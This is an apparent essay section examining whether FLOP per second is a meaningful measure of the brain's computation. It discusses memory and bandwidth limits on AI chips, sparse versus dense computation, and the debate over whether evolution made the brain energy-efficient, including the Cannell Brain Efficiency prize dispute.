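### Can the brain's levels be separated at all?

Some researchers go further than Hinton and argue that the brain has no separate levels. In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru summarise their theory of "biological computationalism", in which "the algorithm is the substrate". They argue that causes in the brain run through ion channels, neurons' branches, circuits and the whole brain at once, with no point at which the algorithm stops and the hardware starts, so that changing the implementation changes the computation.

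Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, think the brain doesn't keep its levels apart as a computer does because doing so would take too much of its limited energy. As an example, they point to neurons that never spike. These neurons merge spikes from many others into one smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more bits per second than a series of spikes. But this example is weak evidence that nobody can model one level without the others, because a program can include the spikes and the voltage and leave out the molecules.

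The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta develops the energy argument in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), using the example of signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four. But a code that uses the arm's range of movement is harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. A digital computer uses few of the physical properties of its parts to compute, and it needs fans and other precautions to stop the rest from interfering. If the fine details of brain tissue didn't matter to thinking, the brain would be wasting most of its capacity to carry information, and Chirimuuta thinks such a wasteful brain couldn't have evolved.

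She concludes that the brain's abilities are "practically medium dependent". They would be independent of the medium only if some formal description both accounted for all the brain's known abilities and was feasible to run on a fundamentally different material. Today's neural networks meet the second condition but not the first. A description that included the brain's molecules might meet the first but would take far too much computation to run.

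In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao uses biological evidence to challenge multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines this as the thesis that many different physical kinds can realise the same mental kind, such as pain. Cao argues that evolution has tangled the brain's metabolism with its information processing. For example, cells use the molecule ATP as fuel, but neurons also respond to it as a signal. Astrocytes, cells that researchers long regarded mainly as support for neurons, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including their startle response.

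This evidence complicates an old thought experiment by Pylyshyn, in which chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs replace a person's brain cells one at a time. Pylyshyn thought the person would probably go on talking as before. But a neuron's inputs and outputs include many chemicals as well as spikes, and it also changes itself in ways that alter its later responses. A chip that did the same job would have to detect and release those chemicals, and might end up much like a cell.

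Functionalists hold that minds depend on what a system does rather than what it's made of. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post on Milinkovic and Aru's theory, gives a functionalist reply. It argues that computers have layers to help engineers understand and maintain them. Brains evolved without engineers, so it's not surprising that they lack these layers. This doesn't show that a layered machine can't do what an unlayered one does. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

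Weather forecasting shows that a model can work even when the system it describes has no cleanly separated levels. Small gusts affect large storms and storms produce gusts, so no scale of the atmosphere is independent of the rest. Forecasters still divide the atmosphere into cells kilometres wide and estimate the average effect of everything smaller. Whether this approach works for the brain depends on how much the small details affect the result, which we can't infer from the lack of a clean boundary between levels.

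Cao expects a version of this reply, that an answer to a problem is the same whether someone speaks it or displays it on a screen. She thinks it confuses the output of a process with the process. Her objection is fair if the question is whether a machine has the same mental states as a person, but it doesn't apply to a FLOP/s estimate for tasks, because Carlsmith's tasks don't specify the process.

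The critics all accept that machines could be capable in some respects. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about machines that reproduce very specific abilities in restricted conditions. Milinkovic and Aru say that digital systems can become more capable. Chirimuuta thinks it is infeasible to build human-like general intelligence on digital hardware, by which she means a system that approximates the brain's own algorithms and has consciousness and understanding. But she allows that neural networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence.

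A stronger claim would be that machines will always fall short of people at some important task unless they reproduce the brain's chemistry. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, describes something like this as one of two forms of the view that consciousness needs biology, and he finds neither fully compelling. If this stronger claim were true, the FLOP/s needed would be closer to the figures for molecules in the Future of Humanity Institute's emulation table, which are 1e25 or more, than to 1e15. But Chirimuuta leaves to future work the question of how much computation a model of the relevant chemistry would take, and nobody in this debate has named a task that requires that chemistry.

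### Capacity, idle time and copies

The lack of a divide between hardware and software therefore doesn't change Carlsmith's question. In his analogy, a town can work out how many bricks would replace a steel bridge even if nobody could take the steel apart and build a school with it. But the town can't treat the bridge as a stock of bricks, and people make a similar mistake when they treat 1e15 FLOP/s as capacity that a brain has available.

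A chip's capacity is its peak rate, so a chip running at 1 percent of its peak has 99 percent of its capacity to spare. A brain doesn't have spare capacity in this sense. If its 1e15 synapses all received 100 spikes per second, a rate some neurons can reach, they would handle 1e17 events per second, at least a hundred times their average. But the brain's energy supply couldn't support that much firing, and a neuron's silence is often part of the signal. If every neuron fired at its maximum rate, the result would be a seizure. Carlsmith's usefulness limit would still give the brain a capacity, but only once someone has defined what programming a brain involves.

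Computers and brains also differ in how their idle capacity can be used. The owner of an AI chip can rent it out overnight to someone who knows nothing about its circuits. An accountant can't use the part of her brain that recognises faces to do the accounts faster. Brains can reassign their tissue to some extent, and in people who have been blind from an early age, areas that normally process vision help with reading Braille. But this takes long practice, and no one chooses the tissue's new function.

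Copying makes the largest difference to the totals. Suppose an accountant's brain runs at the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s and needs 20 years of growing up and education, which comes to about 6e23 FLOP of training. A million human accountants would need 6e29 FLOP, because each has to be trained separately. If a digital accountant took the same 6e23 FLOP to train, its owner could train it once and copy the weights to a million machines. Running them all would still take 1e21 FLOP/s, the same as a million brains, but the training compute per accountant would be a million times lower.

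## What does FLOP per second leave out?

The owner of those million digital accountants would have to buy 1e21 FLOP/s of arithmetic, enough memory to store the numbers, and enough bandwidth to move them to the arithmetic units in time. FLOP/s measures neither memory nor bandwidth, which Carlsmith calls a key limitation of his study. He writes that if a machine can't store the information it needs, or can't move it fast enough, its arithmetic units will be "some combination of useless and inefficiently idle".

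### Memory, bandwidth, delay and links

Memory size is the number of bytes a machine can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read per second. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for several kinds of memory. A flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes but can be read at 4 gigabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 17 minutes. A stack of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips holds 48 gigabytes, and a chip can read all of it in 0.03 seconds.

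Large programs also need links between chips, which are slower than a chip's own memory. According to Nvidia's data sheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, each Rubin chip reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second and exchanges data with the other chips in the rack at 3 terabytes per second. Its share of the network outside the rack is 0.45 terabytes per second.

Delay is the time data take to get from sender to receiver, and more bandwidth doesn't remove it. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models 128 chips jointly running Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers. The chips have to combine partial results three times per layer, which takes 1.5 microseconds each time and adds almost 0.6 milliseconds to every token. The arithmetic for one token takes about 3 microseconds. Most of the remaining time goes on reading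 the weights, and the system produces at most 776 tokens per second for one user. By this estimate, chips with ten times the FLOP/s would produce tokens no faster.

Carlsmith sets all of this aside by assuming that memory, bandwidth and everything else are available in amounts adequate to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, without significant overheads. He also rules out unrealistically large amounts of these resources, because a machine with enough memory could avoid arithmetic altogether. For example, a table with 65,536 entries can hold the product of every pair of 8-bit numbers, so a program could look up each product instead of multiplying. A table of the right response to every possible input would need almost no FLOP, but it would be too large to build.

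Extra computation can also substitute for memory. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time-step. The FLOP/s needed to run even one model of the brain therefore depends partly on how much memory the machine has.

Carlsmith accepts this consequence and warns that nobody can tell from his estimates alone which actual computers could match human performance. People who compare his figure of 1e15 FLOP per second with the rating of a commercial chip ignore this warning.

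### The roofline rule

Engineers have a simple way to tell whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. They first work out its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The fastest the program can run is then

achieved FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

This is called the roofline rule because its graph looks like a roof. The achievable rate rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

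A Rubin chip has a peak rate of 4e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and reads 1.92e13 bytes per second, so a program must perform at least 208 operations for each byte it reads to reach the peak.

A chip performs far fewer operations per second than its peak when a language model is writing an answer for one user. *A3C3* (2026), a survey of AI hardware design, explains that the chip has to reread all of the model's weights from memory for every token. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs one operation per byte read. The speed of its memory therefore limits it to 1.92e13 FLOP/s, or about 0.5 percent of its peak.

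For a model with 100 billion weights, reading the weights from memory takes 10.4 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 96 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would almost double that rate, but doubling its FLOP/s would not change it.

Serving several users at once raises the intensity, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 32 users, the intensity would rise to 32 operations per byte if the weights were the only data. But the chip must also read stored results from each user's conversation, which it can't reuse for the others. Using 8-bit numbers, so that each weight takes one byte, Davies and colleagues calculate 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B with 32 users, and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, another large model. Their baseline chip needs about 560 operations per byte to reach its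 peak.

Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A program limited by bandwidth would have become 17 times faster over that decade, not 80 times faster as FLOP/s alone would predict. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of current designs, concludes that memory, not arithmetic, is the main constraint on speeding up these models.

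### How many chips would one brain need?

Suppose a program has 1e14 synaptic weights, the low end of the usual count, and stores each in one byte, which is enough for the 4 to 5 bits that rat synapses seem to hold. If the program reads every weight ten times a second and performs one FLOP per read, it needs 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Requirement | Amount | One Rubin chip provides | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
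| Arithmetic at 16 bits | 1e15 FLOP/s | 4e15 FLOP/s | 1/4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1e15 bytes per second | 1.92e13 bytes per second | 52 |
| Memory size | 100 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes | 347 |

Holding the weights of one such brain takes 347 chips, even though a single chip has enough FLOP/s to run four. The arithmetic units on those 347 chips would be idle more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The memory estimate is probably too low, because the program must also store which neurons each synapse connects. Labelling one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, several times more than the weight. A 2007 estimate by Fiala, cited by Carlsmith, allows 16 bytes per synapse for the strength and these labels. That comes to 1,600 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 5,600 chips. A program whose connections follow a regular pattern, as in most artificial networks, can avoid storing most of the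 labels.

Cheaper memory could reduce the number of chips. Ma and Patterson describe high-bandwidth flash, a proposed design that would hold 512 gigabytes per stack and supply about as many bytes per second as today's high-bandwidth memory. About 195 stacks would hold 100 terabytes. But frequent rewriting wears out flash, so they recommend it for weights that stay fixed while the model runs. It would be much less suitable for a simulated brain whose synapses change with every experience.

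FLOP per second also leaves out how much data the links between chips can carry. If each neuron fires once a second and the program sends a five-byte label for each spike, the whole brain produces 0.43 terabytes of spike data per second. A neuron's thousands of synapses would be spread over most of the 347 chips, so nearly every chip would need to receive nearly every spike. That would use almost all of a chip's 0.45 terabytes per second of bandwidth outside the rack, even if all of that bandwidth could carry incoming data. The engineers could avoid this by sending each spike to a rack once and copying it to the chips inside.

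FLOP/s gives a closer estimate of the number of chips needed when many instances of a brain-sized network run together. In the discussion under his post *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*, Jake Cannell says that about 1,000 AI chips could run 1,000 instances of a single such network. This is plausible if all the instances share one set of weights. Each instance needs its own memory for its neurons' voltages, but at two bytes per neuron this is only 0.17 terabytes. A thousand instances would then need 272 terabytes, including the shared weights, which would take about 940 Rubin chips to hold. The arithmetic would take 250 chips, about a quarter as many.

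This works only while the copies stay identical. If each copy learns from its own experience by changing its synapses, each needs its own 100 terabytes, and the number of chips per brain goes back up to 347.

Adam Marblestone suggested in Open Philanthropy's notes that much of the brain's hardware might be devoted to distributed memory and look-up. If so, a computer with conventional memory might need many extra operations to find and update the right values, and an estimate that assumes adequate memory doesn't count them.

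### Dense and sparse counts

Few of the brain's neurons fire at any given moment. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a neuron fires in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 milliseconds. Some hardly fire at all, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that these "silent" neurons make up more than 90 percent of a cat's primary visual cortex.

A dense program updates every synapse at every step, while a sparse program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. With one-millisecond steps, a dense program performs 1,000 to 10,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result, because it multiplies by zero wherever no spike has arrived.

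Chips are built mainly for dense work. Their arithmetic units process large blocks of numbers in a fixed pattern, and multiplying by zero is often quicker than checking for zeros and skipping them. Carlsmith quotes the chipmaker Cerebras as saying that in deep learning, often between half and nearly all of the numbers to be multiplied are zero.

Skipping zeros also makes memory harder to use efficiently. High-bandwidth memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, according to Ma and Patterson, so a program that needs only one byte wastes at least 31. A brain simulation can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side and read them together when the neuron fires. But it must then update the voltages of the thousands of neurons those synapses lead to, and those voltages are scattered through memory.

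Still, a sparse program can be worthwhile even if it runs far below the chip's peak speed. Suppose only 1 percent of the multiplications matter. A dense program running at the Rubin chip's peak of 4e15 FLOP/s performs 4e13 useful multiplications per second. A sparse program that performs only the useful ones, at 5 percent of the peak, performs 2e14 per second, five times as many.

Carlsmith's estimate counts only sparse operations. He regards the waste in current chips as an engineering problem, not a basic feature of the brain's tasks, which seems right if the question is what is possible in principle. But a chip's rating usually assumes dense operations. A chip that couldn't skip any zeros would have to update every synapse every millisecond. Even at one FLOP per update, that would take 25 to 250 Rubin chips at their 16-bit peak rate, instead of a quarter of one.

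Chip ratings can also differ in this way. Nvidia's data sheet lists the Rubin chip at 5e16 FLOP/s at 4 bits for running models and 3.5e16 for training them. According to a footnote, the higher figure is a sparse specification and the lower one is dense.

Some language models have also become sparser. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Ma and Patterson point out that this lets developers build much larger models for a modest increase in training cost, but that running them takes more memory and more communication between chips. DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts in a layer, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. This cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about 18 but doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model.

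### Comparing what depends on what

We could keep a single number but count communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring traversed edges per second (TEPS), or how fast a computer can follow connections in a large network. For a brain, this is the usual count of synaptic events per second. With AI Impacts' figures of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain's rate is between 1.8e13 and 6.4e14 TEPS.

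This is a fairer comparison than FLOP/s in one respect, because the computer also has to navigate a large network and can't just multiply numbers already in the right place. AI Impacts notes that a computer with a given score still differs from a brain because it can represent many different networks, not just one.

A rate such as FLOP per second doesn't show which operations have to wait for others. A computation graph does, by representing each operation as a point with an arrow to every operation that uses its result. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) defines the graph's size as its number of points and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The depth determines how quickly the computation could finish on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware.

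A FLOP count leaves out a computation's depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Summing eight numbers takes seven additions whether they are added one at a time or in pairs, so the FLOP count is the same. Adding them one at a time has a depth of seven, because each addition after the first needs the result of the one before. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, has a depth of three. *Faith and Fate* (2023) divides the size of a computation's graph by its depth to get its average parallelism. Counting only the additions, this is 1 for the first method and 2.3 for the second.

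The same thing can happen with whole brains. A hamster has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If it also has a thousandth as many synapses, a hamster-sized brain running at 1,000 times normal speed has the same FLOP/s figure as a human-sized brain at normal speed:

| | Human-sized brain at normal speed | Hamster-sized brain at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e11 |
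| Reads of each synapse per second | 10 | 10,000 |
| FLOP/s | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Memory at one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 0.1 terabytes |
| Time to compute one millisecond of brain activity | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |

Nobody would expect these two systems to do the same things. The fast hamster does more than 16 minutes of hamster thinking every second, but there is no reason to think a hamster could review a scientific paper, however long it thought.

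The human-sized brain's computation graph is also much wider and shallower than the fast hamster's. If a signal in the human-sized brain takes about 10 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, that brain can perform at most 100 steps in sequence each second, with about 1e13 synaptic operations at each step. The fast hamster performs 100,000 steps in sequence each second, with about 1e10 synaptic operations at each step.

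They also need different machines. The human's synapses would fill 347 Rubin chips. The hamster's could fit on one, but reading them fast enough would take the bandwidth of 52. The hamster also has to finish each millisecond of activity in a microsecond, and Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds for a single exchange among more than 16 chips. The human-sized brain has a millisecond for the same step, enough for hundreds of exchanges, so the hamster may be the harder of the two to run on this kind of hardware.

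Comparing graphs is therefore more informative than comparing rates, but it has limitations. To draw the brain's graph, we must first decide which events count as operations, the same problem that made counting them difficult. The graph also describes only one way of doing a task, and another program could do the same task with a different graph. And a graph doesn't reduce to a single number, so we can't use it to say which of two machines is "bigger" when one is wider and the other deeper.

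### Where FLOP/s works well

FLOP/s is a good measure when a program does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads. The standard example is multiplying two large square tables of numbers, or matrices. If each has n rows and n columns, the multiplication takes about 2n³ FLOP. The computer has to read two matrices and write a third. At 16 bits per number, that is 6n² bytes if each number moves only once. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 operations per byte. At n = 6,000, that is 2,000, almost ten times what a Rubin chip needs to reach its peak.

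This also explains LineShine's two very different scores. The supercomputer reached 80 percent of its peak on a benchmark that solves a dense set of equations, which mostly involves multiplying large matrices. It reached less than 1 percent on a benchmark in which most of the numbers are zero and the program does little arithmetic for each number it fetches.

Training a language model is mostly dense work. The chips apply the same weights to a large batch of text at once, so they use each weight many times for each read from memory. The same is true when a finished model processes a long prompt, since all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. Ma and Patterson describe this stage as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic. Delay also matters less in training, because a run takes weeks and no user is waiting for the next token.

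For such work, FLOP/s at a stated precision is a reasonable guide to how long it will take, as long as the links between chips are fast enough. This fits Carlsmith's main reason for choosing the unit: his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed brain-based figures to estimate how much computation it would take to train advanced AI. But running one brain for one person is more like writing one answer for one user. There is only one stream of experience, so the machine has to fetch each weight again every time it is needed and does very little arithmetic per read.

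## Did evolution make the brain an efficient computer?

A machine with enough memory and bandwidth could still need far more or far fewer FLOP/s than the brain has synaptic events per second, depending on how efficiently the brain uses those events. Some people argue that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient, so programmers will struggle to do better. Others argue that evolution tends to produce clumsy designs, so a machine should need much less computation.

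In these arguments, calling a brain or computer "efficient" can mean at least four things: it uses little energy per operation (a synaptic event or a FLOP), it needs few operations to do a task, it needs little experience to learn the task, or it is small and answers quickly.

A brain can do well on one of these and badly on another. If its 20 watts power 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second, each event uses 2e-14 to 2e-12 joules. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 2e-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip, but 1.3e-9 for fetching them from memory, so the brain compares well. But it does terribly on operations per task when sorting 1,000 numbers. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, estimates that this takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds. In that hour the person's synapses handle 3.6e16 to 3.6e18 events, while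 a good sorting program makes about 10,000 comparisons.

People need much less text than AI systems to learn a language. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jake Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion words. The model that Nvidia trained mostly at 4 bits learned from 10 trillion tokens. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because people also learn from seeing and touching things. The brain is also compact, with at least 1e14 synapses in little more than a litre, but its signals travel about a million times more slowly than a chip's.

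### What evolution had to work with

Evolution had to build brains out of living cells, while an engineer can choose silicon, copper or glass. Neurons signal by letting ions through a membrane and then pumping them back out, so even the fastest fire only about 1,000 times a second. Sandberg adds that an organism has to build itself from the inside, and that brains evolved to solve the problems of a particular environment.

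The brain also uses energy to keep its cells alive. Loose estimates in Carlsmith's study for Coefficient Giving put this upkeep, which includes making proteins and fats, at about 40 percent of the brain's energy use. Much of the brain's energy use stays the same whatever the brain is doing. Demanding mental tasks use only 5 percent more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). But eliminating upkeep would cut the brain's energy use by less than half, which hardly matters when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

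The genome is also far too small to specify the brain's wiring. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 6e9 bits. Listing the target neuron of each of 1e14 synapses would take 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times as many. The genes can therefore only supply rules for growing connections, and experience has to determine the rest of the wiring. But this may not be much of a disadvantage, because AI developers also start with simple rules and random weights.

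The size of the birth canal may have limited how large human brains could become, although most of the brain's growth happens after birth. If anything, such a limit would favour brains that fit more computation into each cubic centimetre, so it isn't a reason to expect the brain to be inefficient.

A more serious problem is that evolution can only modify what already exists, and every intermediate step has to work. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. This route was harmless in the giraffe's short-necked ancestors, and no small change could straighten it out later. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than simplifying, so the brain's algorithms may contain similar detours. Evolution may also have been unable to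 use some algorithms that need fewer operations. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one critic points out that such an algorithm might have to perform more of its operations one after another, which is impractical with slow neurons.

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms reproduce, and the ability to multiply ten-digit numbers helped few of our ancestors have more children. Cannell, who otherwise defends the brain's efficiency, concedes in a footnote that the case for the brain being inefficient at such tasks is "quite strong". This matters because many tasks people want machines to do, including Carlsmith's examples of writing software and solving Putnam problems, are also too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain around them.

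### Why brains save energy

There is much better evidence that brains are economical with energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates how much energy the cortex uses in different mammals, assuming that each neuron uses about the same amount. By its figures, a mouse's 13 million cortical neurons use 0.2 kilocalories a day, a macaque's 1.7 billion use 26, and a person's 16 billion use 249. At that rate, an extra billion neurons would use about 16 kilocalories a day, whether or not they helped the animal find food. Selection against useless neurons should therefore be strong.

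The brain's layout keeps its wiring short. *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology, explains that the brain packs its connections in three dimensions, with many between nearby neurons and few between distant ones. Any two neurons are still only a few connections apart. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, argue that limits on geometry, biophysics and energy governed how these networks evolved. Wack (2026) describes a possible recent example. In nine of ten mammal species studied, ion channel density in the cortex follows the same rule, but human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack proposes that the energy saved goes towards long-range wiring, which is plausible but harder to establish than the low density itself.

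Neurons also fire rarely, and many synapses fail to transmit most of the spikes that reach them. Making a synapse more reliable may not be worth the extra energy if the neuron combines thousands of inputs anyway. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tested this idea in a simulated network that learned to recognise objects in pictures. With unreliable synapses, the network's output gave more information about the object relative to the energy the synapses were estimated to use. This is only a model, but it fits the view in Laughlin (2013), *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, that the limits of "feeble neurons" explain much of the brain's unusual style of computing.

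William Levy and Victoria Calvert audited the energy use of the human cortex in 2021. They found that computation, meaning the work neurons do to combine their inputs, uses about 0.1 of the brain's 20 watts. Communication, meaning sending spikes and releasing chemicals at synapses, uses about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. Most of the rest is lost as heat when cells turn glucose into usable fuel, or goes to upkeep and other parts of the brain. Their theory assumes that evolution balanced information against energy, and it has to include the energy used for both computation and communication to predict how many synapses a neuron has. This is some evidence that evolution struck a good balance. However, the 35-to-1 ratio depends on how they separate computation from communication, and a synapse that applies a weight arguably does both.

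### How far is the brain from the physical limit?

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most 7e21 bits per second. How energy-efficient the brain looks compared with this limit depends almost entirely on how much computation we assume it does.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain performs 6.24e18 double-precision operations per second and that each erases 128 bits. This would take at least 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so by this calculation it is almost perfectly efficient. But if we use the same method with 1e15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, the minimum falls to 0.00005 watts, and the brain uses 60,000 times that.

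*Neural computation at the thermal limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) estimates the energy a neuron uses per bit of output. A neuron's voltage has to rise by about 16 millivolts before it fires, and resetting it afterwards takes 2.7e-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, the neuron uses 4.5e-14 joules per bit, more than ten million times the limit. Inhibition and leaking charge make the true figure about a hundred times higher.

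They attribute nearly all of this to communication inside the neuron, from the synapses to the place where spikes begin. If 5,000 synaptic events together raise the voltage there by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3.2 microvolts on average. Thermal noise is about 3.8 microvolts, so the signals could hardly be smaller. On this view, the neuron adds its inputs at close to the physical limit but uses a huge amount of energy to deliver them.

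| What counts as the brain's computation | Energy used ÷ Landauer minimum |
|---|---|
| 6.24e18 double-precision operations per second (*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*) | 1.3 |
| A detailed neuron model at every synapse (Sandberg) | 17 |
| 6 bits per spike (Levy and colleagues) | 1e7 to over 1e9 |
| A neuron's combining of its inputs (Levy and Calvert) | 1e8 |
| 1 bit per spike (Sandberg) | 1e11 |

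Two of these figures come from the same essay, yet they differ by a factor of almost ten billion. Sandberg acknowledges that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. He points out that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

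### The dispute over *Brain Efficiency*

Cannell's essay is the most detailed argument that the brain is close to the practical limit of efficiency. He was interested in how much AI could still improve after it matches people. There is room for about a millionfold improvement if brains are a million times less efficient than hardware could be, but very little if they are near the limit.

Cannell's energy argument has three main premises. The first is that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt of energy, because at Landauer's minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts a bit is wrong about half the time. The second is that each synaptic event is an analog multiplication, which at 8 bits of precision needs about 100,000 charged particles, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The third is that wires lose energy for every nanometre a bit travels, which adds about another watt. He takes the brain's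 power to be 10 watts, which would put it within about a factor of ten of the limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had put the gap at about half a million in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel. That enzyme is almost perfectly efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he asked how a synapse that releases some 10,000 molecules per spike, and then has to collect them, could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a digital circuit doing everything a synapse does would need tens of thousands of transistors.

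*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil, challenges all three premises. A reliable bit may need more energy to store, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Moving a bit also doesn't erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

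The energy needed for one 8-bit multiplication depends heavily on these premises. The best existing digital design erases 512 bits, which takes about 10 electronvolts at Landauer's minimum. If every bit takes 1 electronvolt, as Cannell thinks, the multiplication takes 512 electronvolts. If wiring multiplies this by ten, as he estimates, the total is about 5,000 electronvolts, almost the same as his figure for a synapse. So he is roughly right if his premises about reliability and wiring hold, and wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands if they don't.

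The contest drew more than 100 comments, and DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and spxtr won $150 each. The most concrete result in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* is a counterexample to the wiring premise. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. Byrnes thought the error came from Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which copies the bit to the next and loses energy. In a short metal wire, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile.

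The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman, concluded that the tile model is probably invalid, though he still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The cable is far too thick to fit inside a skull or a chip, so it doesn't show that a brain could be wired to use so little energy. Wires in real chips typically lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, for engineering reasons. Cannell therefore seems to have given a fair figure for current technology and mistaken it for a physical limit.

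Cannell accepted part of the criticism. He said he had always meant limits for conventional computers, which discard the energy in each bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This makes his claim much easier to defend, but also much weaker. The brain may be nearly as efficient as a conventional computer with similar parts could be, and still use millions of times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

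### Cheap operations can still be unnecessary

The number of FLOP/s a machine needs depends on how many operations each task takes. Energy per operation affects the electricity bill, and the amount of data needed to learn a skill affects training compute, because the program must process every example. We can't infer from either how much arithmetic the finished program must do each second.

A brain can use little energy per synaptic event and still use many more events than a task requires. If each event used a million times less energy than it does now, the person sorting 1,000 numbers would use a fraction of a joule instead of 72,000 joules, but their synapses would still handle up to 3.6e18 events to do the work of 10,000 comparisons. Saving energy can even increase the number of operations. A brain might use 100 low-energy, unreliable synapses where one precise multiplication would do,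 and a digital machine would not need to copy all 100.

Cannell's best evidence on operations per task comes from vision, which is a fairer test of a brain than sorting. People can recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second. Since each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, the brain must do this in roughly ten to a hundred steps, which he thinks is close to the minimum. He adds that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex, as one would expect if both had found a good solution.

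But a short sequence of steps can still use far more operations than necessary, because billions of synapses may be active at each step. Similar features also don't show that the brain computes them with as few operations as possible. In the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post, one critic called Cannell's arguments about software far weaker than those about hardware, especially outside vision. Cannell called the software arguments "softer and less quantitative", though he thinks his successful predictions about AI support them.

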